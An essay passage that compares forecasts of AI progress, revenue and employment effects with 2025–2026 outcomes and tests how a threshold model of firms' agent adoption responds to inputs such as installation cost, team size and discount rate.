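In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
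| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Effects on employment and GDP | Not large by now (Todd and most forecasters) | Not large |

AI capability exceeded forecasts by the widest margin, followed by use and revenue, while employment changed about as much as forecasters expected. These results suggest that the lag between capability and job effects is longer than forecasters assumed. They expected small effects on jobs from much weaker AI than today's, and the effects are still small. But the advances are recent, and adoption starts slowly even where firms will soon install agents. Benchmark scores may also have risen more than the abilities employers need.

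How AI progress compares with forecasts depends on which forecasts one uses. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%, but that forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in their own scenario of very rapid AI progress. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026.

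Revenue is a poor guide to replacement. At Fin's prices, a firm pays about $5,900 a year for an agent to handle one support worker's share of the conversations, so $100 billion would pay for the work of about 17 million people. No survey suggests replacement on that scale, so most of the money probably pays for other things, such as helping programmers and answering the public's questions. Some revenue forecasts also look too high. Todd thinks his median of $225 billion for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may be an overestimate, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of news about AI predictions, cites a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections.

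### The inputs that matter most

A forecast of replacement based on thresholds depends on when agents can do the work, how fast the saving grows, how much installation costs, how large firms' teams are, how volatile demand is, how long reorganisation takes and the discount rate. The table starts from the adoption curve above, in which half of firms have installed agents by year 4.7, and changes one input at a time.

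| Input | Faster case | Half of firms by | Slower case | Half of firms by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the saving | 100% a year | Year 2.7 | 10% a year | Year 20 |
| Installation cost | $500,000 | Year 1.3 | $8 million | Year 8.1 |
| Typical team | 160 people | Year 1.3 | 10 people | Year 8.1 |
| Discount rate | 5% | Year 3.4 | 15% | Year 5.5 |
| Volatility | 10% at every firm | Year 4.0 | 40% at every firm | Year 5.6 |

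The growth of the saving affects the forecast most and volatility least, even though the option argument depends on volatility. Volatility delays firms much longer when the saving grows slowly. If the saving grows by 10% a year, raising every firm's volatility from 10% to 40% delays the midpoint by nearly seven years, compared with less than two when the saving grows faster. Volatility therefore matters to a forecast mainly where AI is improving slowly at the work in question or where the price of an agent has already fallen close to zero.

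Halving the installation cost has the same effect as doubling the team size, because either change halves the saving needed per worker. Both quantities are very uncertain, since the cost of connecting an agent ranges from almost nothing to millions of dollars. If the typical team had four people instead of forty and installation still cost $2 million, only about 3% of firms would have installed by year 7, compared with 90% in the example. A small firm would usually pay less, but nobody has published how integration costs vary with firm size.

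A change in the feasibility date moves the curve by the same number of years, if the saving then starts and grows as before. Similarly, reorganising work after installation delays job losses by as long as the reorganisation takes. A three-year redesign would put the midpoint for job losses at about year 7.7, and the higher break-even saving that a redesign requires would push it later.

Estimates of these inputs from firms that already use agents may not hold for other firms. Lee warns that much of the data on how companies use AI is private, and that they adopt it where they expect the highest returns and face the fewest constraints. Early adopters are therefore likely to have cheaper installations, larger teams or steadier work than later ones, so a forecaster who applied their delay to every firm would expect replacement too soon.
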